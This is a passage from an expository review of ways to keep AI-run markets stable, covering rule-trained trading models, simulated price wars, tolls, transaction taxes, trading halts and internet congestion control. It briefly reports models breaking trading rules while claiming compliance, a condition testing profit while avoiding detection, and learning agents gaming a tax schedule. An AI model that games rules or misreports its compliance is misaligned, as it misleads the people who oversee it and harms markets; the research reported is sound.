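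Nobody seems to have trained a trading model on a rulebook in the way Hall proposed. The closest attempt is a small pilot by Sarkar (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Autonomy in Regulated Agentic AI*. Sarkar turned parts of the handbook of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority into 16 principles and used them to train a model that answers questions about compliance. The model also had to recognise which questions to pass to a human expert. Its answers received the score

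score = w₁ × results of automatic checks + w₂ × adherence to the principles − penalty for violations,

where the w's are weights, the checks cover such things as whether a cited rule exists, and another AI judges adherence. Sarkar ranked the model's answers by this score and trained the model to prefer the better ones.

Two runs with the same settings gave opposite results. After training, the share of questions meant for the expert that the model passed on fell from all to half in the first run and rose from half to all in the second. The test had only eight questions, probably two of them for the expert, so each result may depend on a single question. Sarkar rightly presents the pilot as a warning about small tests.

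*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on how well current models follow trading rules that are only in the prompt. It gave models $100,000 in a simulated account and had them make three decisions a day for ten days. Some versions banned trading after the price had moved more than 10% in a day, or banned reselling shares on the day of purchase. A separate program checked each order and blocked any that broke a rule or that the account could not cover. It rejected 8.9% of orders from GPT-6 Astra, 11.5% from Claude Fable and 18.9% from Kimi K3. Most of the rejected orders broke a market rule. Astra's figure was low partly because it placed no orders in about 42% of its sessions.

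All three models had more orders rejected when their goal was maximum profit than when it was good returns within the rules. A goal of making a profit while avoiding detection made no consistent difference, which is mildly reassuring about Hall's last concern. Neither comparison was well controlled, because prices moved differently under each goal.

The models sometimes failed to apply a rule they had just cited. In one session, an older model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, wrote that the price had risen 15.4%, "far exceeding the 10% daily band". It still tried to sell 900 shares, and wrote that the order complied with every rule. Luo and colleagues gave Claude Fable 128 such orders that the program had rejected. Fable approved 8 when given the order alone and 19 when also given the trader's explanation. With an added instruction to check each rule, it approved only 2. The three other models tested as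 auditors showed no clear effect.

A program that blocks bad orders enforces precise rules, such as a daily price limit, more dependably than a model that has learned the rulebook. Training a model would be more useful for rules that depend on an order's purpose, because a program cannot easily tell whether a large sale is meant to mislead other traders.

### A price war among five firms

Three researchers at Princeton University, Karten, Crow and Jin, tested both a stabilising prompt and training in *Agent Bazaar*. Their market is a shop market, where the danger is a price war. Five firms, each run by a language model, sell the same good for 365 simulated days. Each morning they choose a price and decide how much stock to buy. About 30 customers come each day. Each customer looks at one, three or five of the firms, chosen at random, and buys from the cheapest. A firm starts with $500, and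 its daily profit is

price × units sold − $1 × units bought − $2 − 5% of its cash.

The $2 is overhead, and the last term is a tax on cash. A firm that runs out of cash goes bankrupt and leaves the market permanently.

If the firms share the customers equally, each sells six units a day and needs a price of at least $1.33 to cover its costs before the tax. But a firm that undercuts its rivals wins their customers, so the rivals are tempted to go lower still. Cutting prices because others have is procyclical, like selling in a falling market. Once the price drops below $1, every sale loses money.

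Karten, Crow and Jin ran each version of the market three times with each of three models. When customers compared three prices and no firm had a stabilising prompt, 13 of the 15 firms run by Gemini 3 Flash (five in each run) went bankrupt, or 87%, as did 10 of the 15 run by GPT 5.4, or 67%. The surviving firms then charged about three and a half times the unit cost. None of the 15 firms run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 went bankrupt, and their price settled at $1.94. These samples are large enough to show that the models differ, but not to measure small differences.

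The stabilising prompt describes the firm as "a price anchor in this market". It tells the firm never to sell below its costs, not to follow rivals' price cuts and to buy only as much stock as it expects to sell. The firm also sees a record of its own best days, scored for profit and the health of the market. The experiment introduced the instructions and the record together, so it cannot separate their effects.

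The prompt worked well when each customer saw only one price. With three stabilising firms out of five, the bankruptcy rate was 20% for Gemini and 13% for the other two models. When customers compared three prices, more than 80% of the firms run by Gemini and GPT failed, even with three stabilising firms. GPT's rate was higher than with no stabilising firms, though the difference is only a few firms and could be chance. Gemini's rate fell to 7% when all five firms had the prompt. When customers compared all five prices, at least 65% of firms went bankrupt with every model, even if all five were stabilising.

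Counting customers helps to explain this pattern. Suppose that some firms cut their price to the same low level while the others hold the same higher price. A firm that holds its price can then expect the following number of customers a day:

| Firms that cut their price | Customers see 1 price | Customers see 3 prices | Customers see 5 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| One | 6 | 3 | 0 |
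| Two | 6 | 1 | 0 |

If customers see only one price, a firm loses nothing by keeping its price up, because they have no cheaper offer to choose. If they see three prices and two firms cut, only one customer in ten sees neither of the cheap offers, and the three stabilising firms share those few. At a price of $2, each makes $1 a day from its single customer and pays $2 a day in overhead. With the tax, its $500 is gone by about day 64. The two firms that cut to $1.20 share the other 27 customers and can stay in business indefinitely.

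If customers see all five prices, the stabilising firms can unintentionally ruin one another. The prompt gives each firm its own minimum price rather than a shared one, so a firm that charges $2.05 may sell nothing because another charges $2. The arithmetic leaves out the possibility that a cheap firm runs out of stock and its customers go elsewhere.

In the loop-gain model, an agent that refused to join a collective movement kept its weight in the market. Here, a stabilising firm loses most of its sales once a price war begins, so damping agents' share of the market falls just when damping is needed. An agreement on one price would prevent this but would look much like a cartel.

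### Training a firm to hold its price

Since the prompt failed under strong competition, Karten, Crow and Jin trained Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model with nine billion parameters. They used a reinforcement learning method called REINFORCE++, in which the model plays through many short markets and the training program compares the reward from each with a baseline. The reward took the health of the whole market into account, so it was a mixed reward of the kind described earlier.

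Training of this sort can push a model so far from its original behaviour that it stops producing sensible output. To prevent this, developers add a penalty for moving away from the original model. For each word or fragment of a word that the model writes, the training program minimises

−A × log π + 0.2 × (log π − log π₀)²,

where A is how much better than the baseline the result was, π is the probability that the model now gives to that word, and π₀ is the probability that the original model gave it.

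Squaring the difference turned out to be important. Suppose the original model would have chosen a word half the time and the trained model chooses it only 5% of the time. The difference between the logarithms of these probabilities is about −2.3, and squaring it gives a penalty of about 5.3 before weighting. Without the square, the negative number counts as a bonus for moving away from the original model, and the model's behaviour collapsed when Karten and colleagues trained it that way.

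The opponents ran on a frozen copy of the original model. Training began with markets in which all five firms played the stabilising role, and added markets with fewer stabilising firms as the model improved. It added markets with four once the share of firms that survived passed 60%, markets with three above 75%, and markets with two or one above 85%.

Training ran for 27 rounds of 32 markets each and took about a day on a single processor. The stability score is the share of firms that survive multiplied by one minus a measure of price volatility. It rose from 0.39 to 0.64 when the model trained with five stabilising firms, and to 0.62 with the changing mix. The share of all firms that survived rose from 21% to 87%, and the share of rivals without the stabilising role that survived rose from 0% to 68%. Karten and colleagues consider the rivals' survival the most important result, because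 it suggests that the trained firms protected others as well as themselves.

The improvement is large, but the test was easier than the one the prompts had failed, because each training market lasted 32 days instead of 365. If firms again started with $500, one that never bought or sold anything would survive until about day 51, so a firm could get through a training market just by avoiding heavy losses. The researchers also write that the model kept the market stable when competitive firms outnumbered it, but their example is a stage where stabilising firms were the majority, three out of five.

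Another weakness, which Karten and colleagues acknowledge, is that the opponents were frozen. They could react to prices from day to day, but they never learned from one market to the next. A real competitor would notice that one firm never lowers its price and would learn to charge slightly less.

*Agent Bazaar* also ranks 20 models on an Economic Alignment Score, which is the average of their scores for stability, resistance to fraud, survival and profit. The trained model came first with 0.79, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.60), the untrained Qwen model (0.47) and GPT 5.4 (0.38). The fraud score comes from a second simulated market, in which one seller uses several false identities to pass off bad cars as good ones.

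This ranking is less informative than the results for each market, partly because the trained model had practised on markets scored in this way and the others had not. Each part of the score is also relative to the best model in the comparison, so if a new model earned twice the highest profit so far, the profit part of every other model's score would halve. The scores do support the conclusion that larger models are not automatically better at this. Mistral 7B scored 0.57, while Hermes 4, with 405 billion parameters, scored 0.18.

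### What a price of $2 can hide

After training, prices settled near $2, or twice the unit cost. That is well below what the surviving firms charged after a crash, and close to the $1.94 that Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached without this training. The model may have learned not to overreact to rivals' price cuts, or it may simply have learned to charge $2.

No independent replication of these results seems to have appeared yet. In the most relevant later work, *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) trained small language models to set prices in a market with two firms. They were studying collusion, but their method can also show how an agent reacts to a shock. They copied a running market, forced one firm in the copy to cut its price by 10% for one period, and compared the other firm's behaviour in the two versions. They also varied the model's rival during training, then had the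 trained model play against a copy of itself.

| Rival during training | Usual price between two copies | Response to a forced 10% cut |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model, also learning | Close to the competitive price | None |
| A program that repeats the model's last price | Twice the unit cost | None |
| A program that often undercuts | Twice the unit cost | Matches the cut in full |

The agents in the last two rows charge the same price but respond to a price cut in opposite ways. One ignores the cut, which stops it from spreading, while the other matches it and passes the shock on in full. With matching, most of the cut remained after eight periods in Tran and Yu's market. In two of nine training runs against the undercutting program, the copies went on to undercut each other in a price war. None of this behaviour was visible in prices and profits in normal times.

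Agent Bazaar's trained firms had also faced opponents that undercut them, but their assigned role included an instruction not to follow. They may therefore have learned the more useful behaviour. Forcing a price cut in a copy of the market would test this directly.

Changing the unit cost would also be informative. The model that Tran and Yu trained against a learning copy of itself learned to add a fixed half unit to its costs. When they multiplied all amounts of money by ten, it still added half a unit, although the competitive markup was now almost five. If Agent Bazaar's model has similarly learned to charge a fixed $2, it would sell at a loss once its costs rose to $2.50.

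Tran and Yu also found that reward alone does not teach a model something it hardly ever tries. A short, costly price war would have stopped the undercutting program and been profitable in the long run. But in each training run, the model tried this only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 chances, and it never learned to do it. Buying in a crash may be similarly hard to learn, since it is unusual and often loses money at first.

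A prompt can help by getting the model to try the unusual action, so that training has something to reinforce. Agent Bazaar's stabilising role may have worked in this way. Tran and Yu used a more forceful method, inserting a price war in place of one in ten of the model's responses to undercutting. The model learned to use price wars in all four training runs, but in three of them it mostly used them only in situations like those where Tran and Yu had inserted them. An agent that has practised buying in one kind of simulated crash might likewise do nothing in a crash that starts differently.

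## Charges, duties and trading halts that change what agents gain

Charges, duties and trading halts change what an agent's actions cost or earn and leave the agent as selfish as before. They do not depend on what it has practised in training. But someone has to work out the right charge, which takes knowledge of the whole system.

### A toll on the faster road

*Studies on Robust Social Influence Mechanisms* (Brown and Marden, 2024) works through an example that the economist Arthur Pigou published in 1920. Drivers can take either of two roads. The wide one always takes an hour. The narrow one takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers who use it. Since the narrow road is never slower, every driver takes it, and every trip takes an hour.

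The average time over both roads is

x × x + (1 − x) × 1 = 1 − x + x²,

which is lowest when x is 1/2. Half the drivers then need an hour and the others 30 minutes, an average of 3/4 of an hour. Selfish drivers do not keep to this split, because anyone on the wide road could save half an hour by switching.

A driver who switches to the narrow road slows everyone already on it. Travel time there rises one for one with x, the share of all drivers who use the road and suffer the delay, so the harm to others is 1 × x, or 1/2 at the best split. Suppose an hour of time is worth 1 and the road's owner charges a toll of 1/2. The narrow road then costs x + 1/2, and the wide one still costs 1. The two are equal when x is 1/2, so selfish drivers now choose the best split.

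The average driver saves 15 minutes, but the owner of the road collects the whole gain. Drivers on the narrow road spend 30 minutes travelling and pay a toll worth another 30 minutes. No driver is better off than before until the owner returns the money, for example as an equal refund to all.

When travel times rise linearly with traffic, as here, selfish drivers on any network take at most 4/3 of the lowest possible total time. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that this limit also holds, averaged over time, for "no-regret" learning programs, which in the long run do about as well as if they had always made the single best choice. Charges and payments can also change how learning programs behave. In *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026), a Q-learning agent could travel fast and pollute, or take a less rewarding detour that reduced pollution. A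 simple subsidy led it to choose the detour more often. The experiment had only one polluter, so it does not show how competing agents would respond.

To set the toll, the designer must know how long each road takes, how much traffic there is and what drivers' time is worth. If drivers valued an hour at twice the assumed amount, the toll would deter them only half as much. Three quarters of them would take the narrow road, and the average trip would take 0.81 hours instead of 0.75.

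A wrong toll can also be worse than none. Brown and Marden show this with a road network that has a shortcut that takes no time to drive. At full traffic, so many drivers use the shortcut, and crowd the same narrow roads to do so, that every trip takes 2 hours. A toll that keeps them off the shortcut cuts this to 1.5 hours. With a tenth of the traffic, the same toll lengthens a trip from 0.2 hours to 1.05 hours.

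A toll that varies with traffic avoids this mistake. It equals the traffic on a road times the rate at which travel time rises with traffic, so on Pigou's narrow road it is x. To set it, the designer needs information about that road only. The toll gives the best result on any network, provided that everyone values time equally. Brown and Marden find that even this toll can make congestion worse when drivers value time differently and the designer does not know how their values differ.

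### Charging for debt or charging for sales

In a falling market, the loss that each sale imposes on other holders corresponds to the delay. Each of the hundred funds described earlier gained 1.5 or 2 cents a year by owing $80 instead of $79, depending on what the other funds did. A charge of slightly more than 2 cents a year on the eightieth dollar would make $79 the better choice in both cases. All the funds would then break even instead of losing a cent, and none would pay the charge, because none would borrow that dollar. Jeanne and Korinek's tax on debt follows the same logic.

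A fee on sales that rises with market stress seems more direct, since it applies when selling does the most harm. It can deter an agent that sells by choice. But a fund whose lender wants money back has to sell anyway, and the fee takes part of what it raises. In the same example, a 1% fall in prices forced a fund to sell $4 of assets. With a fee of f on each dollar sold, it has to sell

0.8/(0.2 − f) dollars.

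A 2% fee raises the sale to $4.44, which pushes the price down further. The fee would need an exemption for forced sales, but every seller would then have a reason to claim that its sale was forced.

Margins have a similar timing problem. Suppose a trader has $10 of capital and the margin is 5% in calm markets and 15% in a crash. The trader can hold $200 of assets in calm markets but must cut this to $67 in the crash, even without any losses. If the margin is always 10%, the trader can hold $100 throughout, and no rise in the margin forces a sale. The drawback is that the trader holds less in calm markets, much as a bank building a capital buffer can lend less in ordinary years. A lender also takes more risk if it keeps the margin at 10% when prices are swinging widely, so it may not do so unless a regulator requires it.

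### What transaction taxes have done

Transaction taxes take a small percentage of each purchase. Supporters since John Maynard Keynes in the 1930s have argued that these taxes deter speculators who destabilise prices. But they also deter traders who buy when a price has fallen too far, so theory alone cannot show whether the taxes make prices steadier.

Cappelletti, Guazzarotti and Tommasino (2016) review the earlier evidence in *The stock market effects of a securities transaction tax*. After Sweden introduced a tax in 1984 and raised it in 1986, trading fell sharply but volatility did not clearly change. In a study of four Asian markets, volatility fell in 6 of 13 episodes, about what chance would produce. Volatility rose after China increased its tax in 1997. Most of these studies compared a market before and after the change, so other events at the time may explain their results.

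Italy's tax allowed a better comparison because it covered only shares in companies worth more than €500 million. From March 2013, buyers of those shares paid 0.12% on exchanges and 0.22% elsewhere. Cappelletti and colleagues studied roughly 240 shares, about 70 of them taxed. They found that the tax widened the gap between buying and selling prices and raised volatility, but hardly changed the volume of trading on the exchange. They think it discouraged stabilising traders more than destabilising ones.

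Taxed shares became more volatile only relative to untaxed ones, because volatility fell in both groups after March 2013. Typical daily volatility went from 2.09% to 1.86% for taxed shares and from 2.04% to 1.66% for untaxed ones. The finding about the price gap is harder to interpret because untaxed shares started with a gap almost eight times as wide. The median gap fell by 0.8 percentage points for untaxed shares and by only 0.1 for taxed ones, but each gap shrank by a little under 40%. However, Cappelletti and colleagues found broadly similar results when they compared companies just above and just below the €500 million threshold, which are more alike.

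France introduced a tax in 2012, also only on shares in large companies. Capelle-Blancard and Havrylchyk (2016) found that it reduced trading but had no significant effect on volatility or on how far a trade moves the price. Paris School of Economics' *The Impact of the French Securities Transaction Tax on Market Liquidity* gives the reduction in trading as about 20%. *The Impact of Financial Transaction Taxes* (Eichfelder, Noack and Noth, 2022) concluded that most of the drop in trading was temporary and found weak evidence of a lasting fall in volatility. France raised the rate from 0.3% to 0.4% in April 2025, according to *Financial Transaction Tax*, a study by the trade body AMAFI.

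The design of these taxes left room for avoidance. Coelho (2014, *Dodging Robin Hood*) found that traders responded strongly to both countries' taxes by switching to untaxed assets, trading before the tax began, or moving to other platforms and instruments. Italy also taxed only a buyer's net purchases at the end of the day, so a program that bought and sold the same shares within a day paid no transaction tax on them. A separate 0.02% charge covered some orders that traders changed or cancelled within half a second. AI agents would probably find ways to avoid such taxes faster than people do.

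Small, flat taxes have therefore not reliably made prices steadier, and Italy's seems to have made them more volatile. A charge that is close to zero in calm markets and high in a crash might work differently, but the Italian and French taxes did not test this.

### Paying market makers to stay

An exchange can also pay for stabilising behaviour. Many exchanges give market makers rebates on their trades, sometimes in return for accepting a duty to keep offering to buy and sell. Fulfilling this duty costs little on most days, but it becomes expensive in a crash.

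Suppose a market maker earns $1,000 a day in rebates, or $250,000 over 250 trading days, and expects to lose $400,000 if it keeps buying through the one crash of the year. If the exchange pays the rebate per trade, the market maker gives up about $1,000 by leaving for the day. If it forfeits the whole year's rebates by leaving, it still saves $150,000. Staying is worthwhile only if leaving would forfeit more than $400,000, or $1,600 per trading day. Even then, a market maker that has run out of capital cannot keep buying, as many of the New York Stock Exchange's specialists found in 1987.

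Some evidence from France suggests that traders value such schemes. Eichfelder and colleagues found that after the tax, trading moved towards liquid shares in the Supplemental Liquidity Provider programme, in which the exchange rewards firms for quoting prices. But those shares were easy to trade anyway, so the shift does not show that the programme made prices steadier, let alone that the firms would have kept quoting prices in a crash.

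### Letting a program learn the charge

Agents change their behaviour in response to a charge, which can make the original calculation of that charge wrong. Some researchers have therefore trained a second program, the outer learner, to set the charges. It chooses a schedule of charges, the inner agents adapt, and it adjusts the schedule based on the result. Most of this work concerns income tax.

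The best-known early example is *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021). Four or ten learning agents gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses for income. A planner set tax rates at the start of each of ten "years" and divided the revenue equally among the agents. It could observe their trades but not their skill levels. In one version, its objective was the product of equality and productivity. To keep training stable, Zheng and colleagues first trained the agents under random tax rates, so that they learned to respond to many schedules before the planner began to optimise.

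In a simple economy where each agent decided only once how much to work, the planner found nearly the same tax rates as the Saez formula, a standard result in tax theory. In the larger economy with four agents, the planner beat that formula by 12% on equality times productivity. With ten agents, it did so by 8.6%.

The formula did worse partly because it leaves out how agents affect one another. A higher rate on the richest agent made that agent buy less wood and stone, which lowered the income of poorer agents who were not in that tax bracket. The agents' sensitivity to taxes was 0.87 by a standard estimate, but the formula worked best when Zheng and colleagues set it to about 3, more than three times the estimate. A charge on large sellers could likewise affect whoever trades with them.

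The agents also learned to game the schedule. The planner had set the highest rates on middle incomes, so high earners alternated between years of high and low income. Suppose the rate is 60% on income between 40 and 160 and 10% on everything else. An agent that earns 160 in each of two years pays 76 a year, or 152 in total. If it earns 40 in one year and 280 in the next, it pays 4 and then 88, or 92 in total. Agents did not do this under a US-style schedule, where rates only rise with income, so uneven earnings save no tax. A stress fee with a low rate just before a threshold would similarly encourage traders to sell early. The planner achieved its gains despite the gaming because it trained with agents that were already trying to avoid its taxes.

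In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the learners with 100 copies of a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B. Each copy had its own biography and decided how many hours to work. Another copy set the taxes and could change each rate by up to 20 percentage points a year.

The planner did much better when it changed taxes less often. It reached 62% of the estimated best result with a tax year of 8 steps, 85% with 64 steps and 90% with 128 steps. Longer years brought no further improvement. Agents needed about 120 steps to adjust, so with shorter years the planner evaluated each tax schedule before their behaviour had settled. The length of the year is the likely cause of the difference, because the planner had roughly as many chances to change taxes in the 8-step run as in the 128-step run.

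Those percentages may be too favourable, because Karten and colleagues searched for the best result among schedules close to the planner's own, and a very different schedule might be better. Their experiments also show that who chooses the planner matters. When three workers elected the planner every year, two kept electing each other, and the third ended up about 25% worse off.

The need for slow changes is a serious limitation in a market, because a crash can be over in minutes, long before agents have adapted to a new charge and the planner has learned from their response. The planner would instead have to learn in a simulator how the charge should depend on stress, and the exchange would then announce the whole schedule in advance. Neither experiment tested this approach.

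### Halts, and the rush to get out first

A circuit breaker stops trading for everyone once prices move by a set amount. A kill switch shuts down a single program, or all the programs of one firm. In July, Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) reported that the Bank was considering kill switches for AI trading.

A halt gives buyers time to return, as the five-second pause in May 2010 may have done. But traders who see a long halt coming have a reason to sell early. Suppose an agent needs cash today. It can sell now at a price 1% lower, or risk being stuck in a closed market, which would cost it 5%. It should sell if the chance of a halt is above 20%. If a thousand agents use the same estimate, they all start selling when it passes 20%, and their sales make the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect, and Avanidhar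 Subrahmanyam showed in a 1994 model that the effect can make prices more volatile.

One example comes from China's stock market in January 2016, when a new rule stopped trading for 15 minutes if an index of large companies moved 5% and closed the market for the day if it moved 7%. The index fell past both limits on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule. On 7 January it fell 5% within 15 minutes of the opening, and when trading resumed, the fall reached 7% within a minute or two. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

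The limits were so close together that after the first halt, everyone knew a further fall of about 2% would stop them from trading until the next day. The speed of the second fall fits the magnet effect well. But investors were also worried about a weakening currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders, so prices would probably have fallen without the rule. The 2010 pause was so short that being caught in it did traders little harm.

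A kill switch has a different drawback, because it may also switch off agents that were buying from people who needed to sell. In the loop-gain model, if a regulator switches off half of all agents, the remaining agents' combined reaction halves, and so does g. But if the loss of those buyers makes each remaining trade move the price twice as far, g returns to its original value. The switch works better against one faulty program than against a large group of agents that are all doing what their developers intended.

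Both tools work best on an exchange, where everyone can see a single price and one operator can stop all trading. In the speech *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, Adrian (2026) of the International Monetary Fund warned that AI could bring fast automated trading to less liquid markets. Circuit breakers and kill switches may be less effective there. Many bonds, for instance, trade privately between dealers and clients, so there may be no current price to trigger a halt, and a firm that one dealer turns away can call another.

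### Wealth managers that all sell at once

Another option is to keep the market open but limit how much agents can trade in a day. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) tests such a limit and several other measures in a simulated market where automated agents manage money for ordinary investors. The agents follow fixed rules and are not language models, but Kohli used measurements of real models to set how similar the agents' opinions are. In the standard version, the agents hold 5% of the market. They trade 20 stocks whose returns Kohli resampled from 33 years of US data.

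The agents trade to act on their opinions about shares and to manage each client's risk, which they check every day. They shift money between shares more often after large market moves, because clients open the app then. Half of the agents have a volatility target, which reduces a client's shareholdings when prices swing more. Three in ten have a drawdown rule, which halves the holdings once the client has lost 15% from the peak.

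In a simplified version of the model, Kohli derives how far such selling feeds on itself. The result, the "synchronised-liquidation multiplier", is 1/(1 − κ), the earlier loop-gain formula with κ in place of g. Here

κ = agents' share of the market × fraction of their money under a risk rule × selling per unit of price fall × price effect of selling.

Suppose agents hold 5% of the market and a risk rule governs half of that money. A 1% fall makes the portfolios under the rule sell 1.2% of their value, and selling 1% of the whole market lowers prices by 5%. Then κ is 0.05 × 0.5 × 1.2 × 5, or 0.15, and the total move is about 18% larger than the initial shock. With these numbers, the selling would continue without limit once agents held a third of the market.

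The multiplier mattered little in the full simulation, where each further sale moves the price less than the one before. Selling four times as much moves it only twice as far, as researchers have found for large orders in real markets. Kohli found that in the worst 1% of cases, agents pushed the market down over five days by at least 0.62% when they held 1% of the market, 1.41% when they held 5% and 2.16% when they held 15%. Even when Kohli made the price effect proportional to sales, gave every agent a risk rule and let agents hold 20% of the market, κ was only about 0.06. Most of the damage seems to have come from agents reacting at the same time to the same outside shock rather than to one another's sales.

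Speed made this worse. When opinions were identical, agents that checked risk daily and traded immediately caused extreme falls 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those caused by an older kind of automated adviser, which reviewed each client about once a month and different clients on different days.

Kohli then tested ways to reduce the falls. The figures below are changes in the worst-1% measure, with 95% confidence intervals.

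| Change | Effect on extreme falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equally popular AI providers instead of one dominant one | 0% (±5) |
| Much more personalised opinions | +6% (±3) |
| Large random changes to each agent's opinions | +12% (±4) |
| Spreading each trade over 5 days | −24% (±6) |
| Spreading each trade over 10 days | −36% (±10) |
| Giving agents different risk-rule settings | −52% (±6) |
| Limiting agents' trading once it passes 20% of daily volume | −35% (±4) |
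| Different settings, 5-day trades and the trading limit together | −63% (±4) |

Using more providers made the agents' opinions more varied, but those opinions were mostly about which shares to own. An agent acting on such an opinion sells one share to buy another, which hardly moves the market as a whole. Risk rules make agents sell everything at once, and the rules respond to price swings in the same way whichever AI model formed the opinion. Different settings for these rules spread the sales out, because some agents start to sell earlier than others.

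Having more providers did help when one of them failed. Kohli gave one provider's agents falsely pessimistic news for five days. The market fell by up to 1.05% when that provider served 80% of agents, but by only 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers. When the false news reached every provider, the number of providers made almost no difference. In a real crisis, a popular model might advise all its users to leave the stock market, which would be more like the single-provider test than like ordinary differences of opinion about shares. So the table probably understates the value of having several providers.

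The results for slower trading differ from Kohli's simplified theory, which suggests that spreading trades out helps with volatility targets but not with drawdown rules. If a large sale lowers the price by 5% in one day, the squared move is 25. Five daily moves of 1% have squares that add up to only 5, so a volatility target reacts less to them. The total loss is 5% either way, so a drawdown rule should react just as strongly.

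The full model gave the opposite result. When every agent had a volatility target, spreading trades over five days reduced extreme falls by 19%, while varying the settings reduced them by 65%. With drawdown rules alone, spreading trades reduced extreme falls by 34%, and varying the settings reduced them by 8%, which was not statistically significant. Volatility targets mostly responded to swings that the agents had not caused, and slower selling cannot remove those. Drawdown rules caused sudden large sales. The effect of a sale on the price fades over time, so spreading these sales out reduced the loss and set off fewer further sales. Varying the settings of drawdown rules mattered less because clients with different portfolios already reached the 15% loss at different times.

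Kohli replayed past crashes with agents holding 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points without the three measures and by 2.5 points with all three combined, though the second figure is very uncertain. In the slower decline of 2008, the agents sold early and bought back before the bottom, so the market's lowest point was slightly higher than without them.

Clients did not measurably lose from the combined measures, but the estimates varied widely between versions of the model, so a moderate loss is still possible. The trading limit also needs the other two measures, because on its own it applied on about 15% of days, compared with 0.7% in the combination. A stricter version reduced extreme falls by 59% but restricted trading on more than half of all days.

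Kohli's conclusion that selling does not become self-reinforcing depends on other traders staying in the market. In one variation, sales moved prices up to three times as far under stress, and one of three simulated markets collapsed. With the combined measures, all three remained stable.

The agents' fixed rules also make the trading limit look safer than it might be. The agents never sell early, before the limit restricts them, as people may have done in China. The model also leaves out traders like Hall's Flo, who could notice that a large sale will take five days and sell ahead of it. Kohli acknowledges that such traders could make the falls worse, though others might dampen them by buying what the agents sell.

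## Backing off in data networks, power grids and common pools

Kohli's automated wealth managers caused smaller crashes when their risk rules had different settings. German engineers had used the same remedy years earlier on several hundred thousand solar installations. Computers on the internet have acted countercyclically for even longer, slowing down when a line they share fills up. They receive no payment each time they do this. Language models that share a server, a budget or a fishery have so far been worse at holding back.

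### The collapse of October 1986

In October 1986, the data link between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, 400 yards apart, slowed from 32,000 bits per second to 40. A page of text that used to take half a second to send now took almost seven minutes. The internet had only about 10,000 users at the time, according to *Unjamming the Information Superhighway and saving the Internet*, a short history by the US research network ESnet.

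Computers send data in small pieces called packets, and the receiver confirms each one. If no confirmation arrives within a time limit, the sender treats the packet as lost and sends another copy. Jacobson and Karels (1988), in *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, showed that the usual method of setting this limit worked only up to about 30% of a network's capacity. Above that, senders began to resend packets that were only waiting in a queue. The copies made the queues longer, so more confirmations missed the time limit and senders sent still more copies.

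Jacobson and Karels described the queue with an equation that closely resembles the loop-gain model:

load now = new traffic + γ × load a moment ago,

where γ is the fraction of the old load that is still there, including the copies it has caused. With a steady flow of new traffic, the load settles at new traffic/(1 − γ) if γ is below 1. Otherwise it grows exponentially, and it stops growing only if senders cut their traffic at least as fast as the queue builds up.

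Part of the remedy was a better timer, which adjusted for how much delays varied and made the wait much longer after each failed attempt. Another part, slow start, made a new connection begin with one packet and double the number every round trip (the time for a packet to arrive and its confirmation to return). Before slow start, a computer on a fast local network could send its opening burst at 200 times the speed of the long-distance line. Such a burst often left the connection resending packets continuously.

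### Add one, halve on loss

The best-known part of the remedy is three lines of code that control how many packets a sender may have in transit at once. After each round trip without a loss, the sender raises this number by one. When it loses a packet, it cuts the number in half.

Backing off after a lost packet works because the loss is a fairly reliable sign of congestion. On most routes at the time, less than 1% of packets were lost to damage, so a missing packet had probably reached a full queue. A competing proposal to have the network mark packets as a warning to senders required changes to every gateway, which using losses as the signal did not.

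Packet losses show that a sender is sending too much, but the sender gets no signal when capacity is free, so it has to keep sending slightly more to find out. It adds only one packet at a time because a queue forms easily and takes a long time to clear.

In *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance*, Chiu and Jain (1989) explained why the rule also leads to equal shares. Suppose two senders, A and B, use a line that drops packets whenever they together have 100 in transit. A starts with 82 and B with 18.

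| Loss | A before | B before | A after halving | B after halving | Fairness before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 18 | 41 | 9 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 66 | 34 | 33 | 17 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 58 | 42 | 29 | 21 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 54 | 46 | 27 | 23 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 52 | 48 | 26 | 24 | 1.00 |

After each loss, the senders have 50 packets in transit. They each add one per round trip, so the next loss comes 25 round trips later. Adding the same number to both leaves the gap between them unchanged, while halving both halves the gap. It therefore shrinks from 64 to 32, 16, 8 and 4. The last column is a standard measure of fairness,

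(sum of all shares)²/(number of senders × sum of the squared shares),

which is 1 when everyone has the same share and 1/n when one of n senders has everything.

Other rules do not have this effect. If both senders subtracted a fixed number of packets after a loss, A would stay 64 ahead. If both grew by a percentage between losses, A would always have 82% of the line. Chiu and Jain found that, among all linear rules that use only a yes-or-no signal of overload, a proportional cut and a fixed increase reach equal shares fastest. Neither sender needs information about how many others there are or how much they send.

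Their proof assumes that all senders receive the signal at the same moment, which Gorinsky and Vin (2002), in *Extended Analysis of Binary Adjustment Algorithms*, call unrealistic. A full queue may drop one sender's packets but not another's, so senders cut their traffic at different times. This can help, because if all senders halve their traffic at once, part of the line may stand idle. In 1993, Sally Floyd and Van Jacobson proposed that gateways drop a few packets at random before their queues are full, partly to stop senders from slowing down together.

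### What a sender gains by not backing off

Jacobson and Karels put their changes into Berkeley Unix, a widely used operating system, so most people who ran it never had to decide anything about congestion. The new code also benefited them directly, since a connection that keeps resending packets delivers little to its own user. By contrast, the cautious fund in the earlier example lost money whenever it alone cut its debt.

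But backing off is not always in a sender's interest. In the two-sender example, suppose that a sender adds a packets per round trip, cuts its traffic by a fraction c at each loss, and makes T round trips between losses. Once the pattern repeats, each cut has to equal the growth since the last one, so just before a loss the sender has

a × T/c

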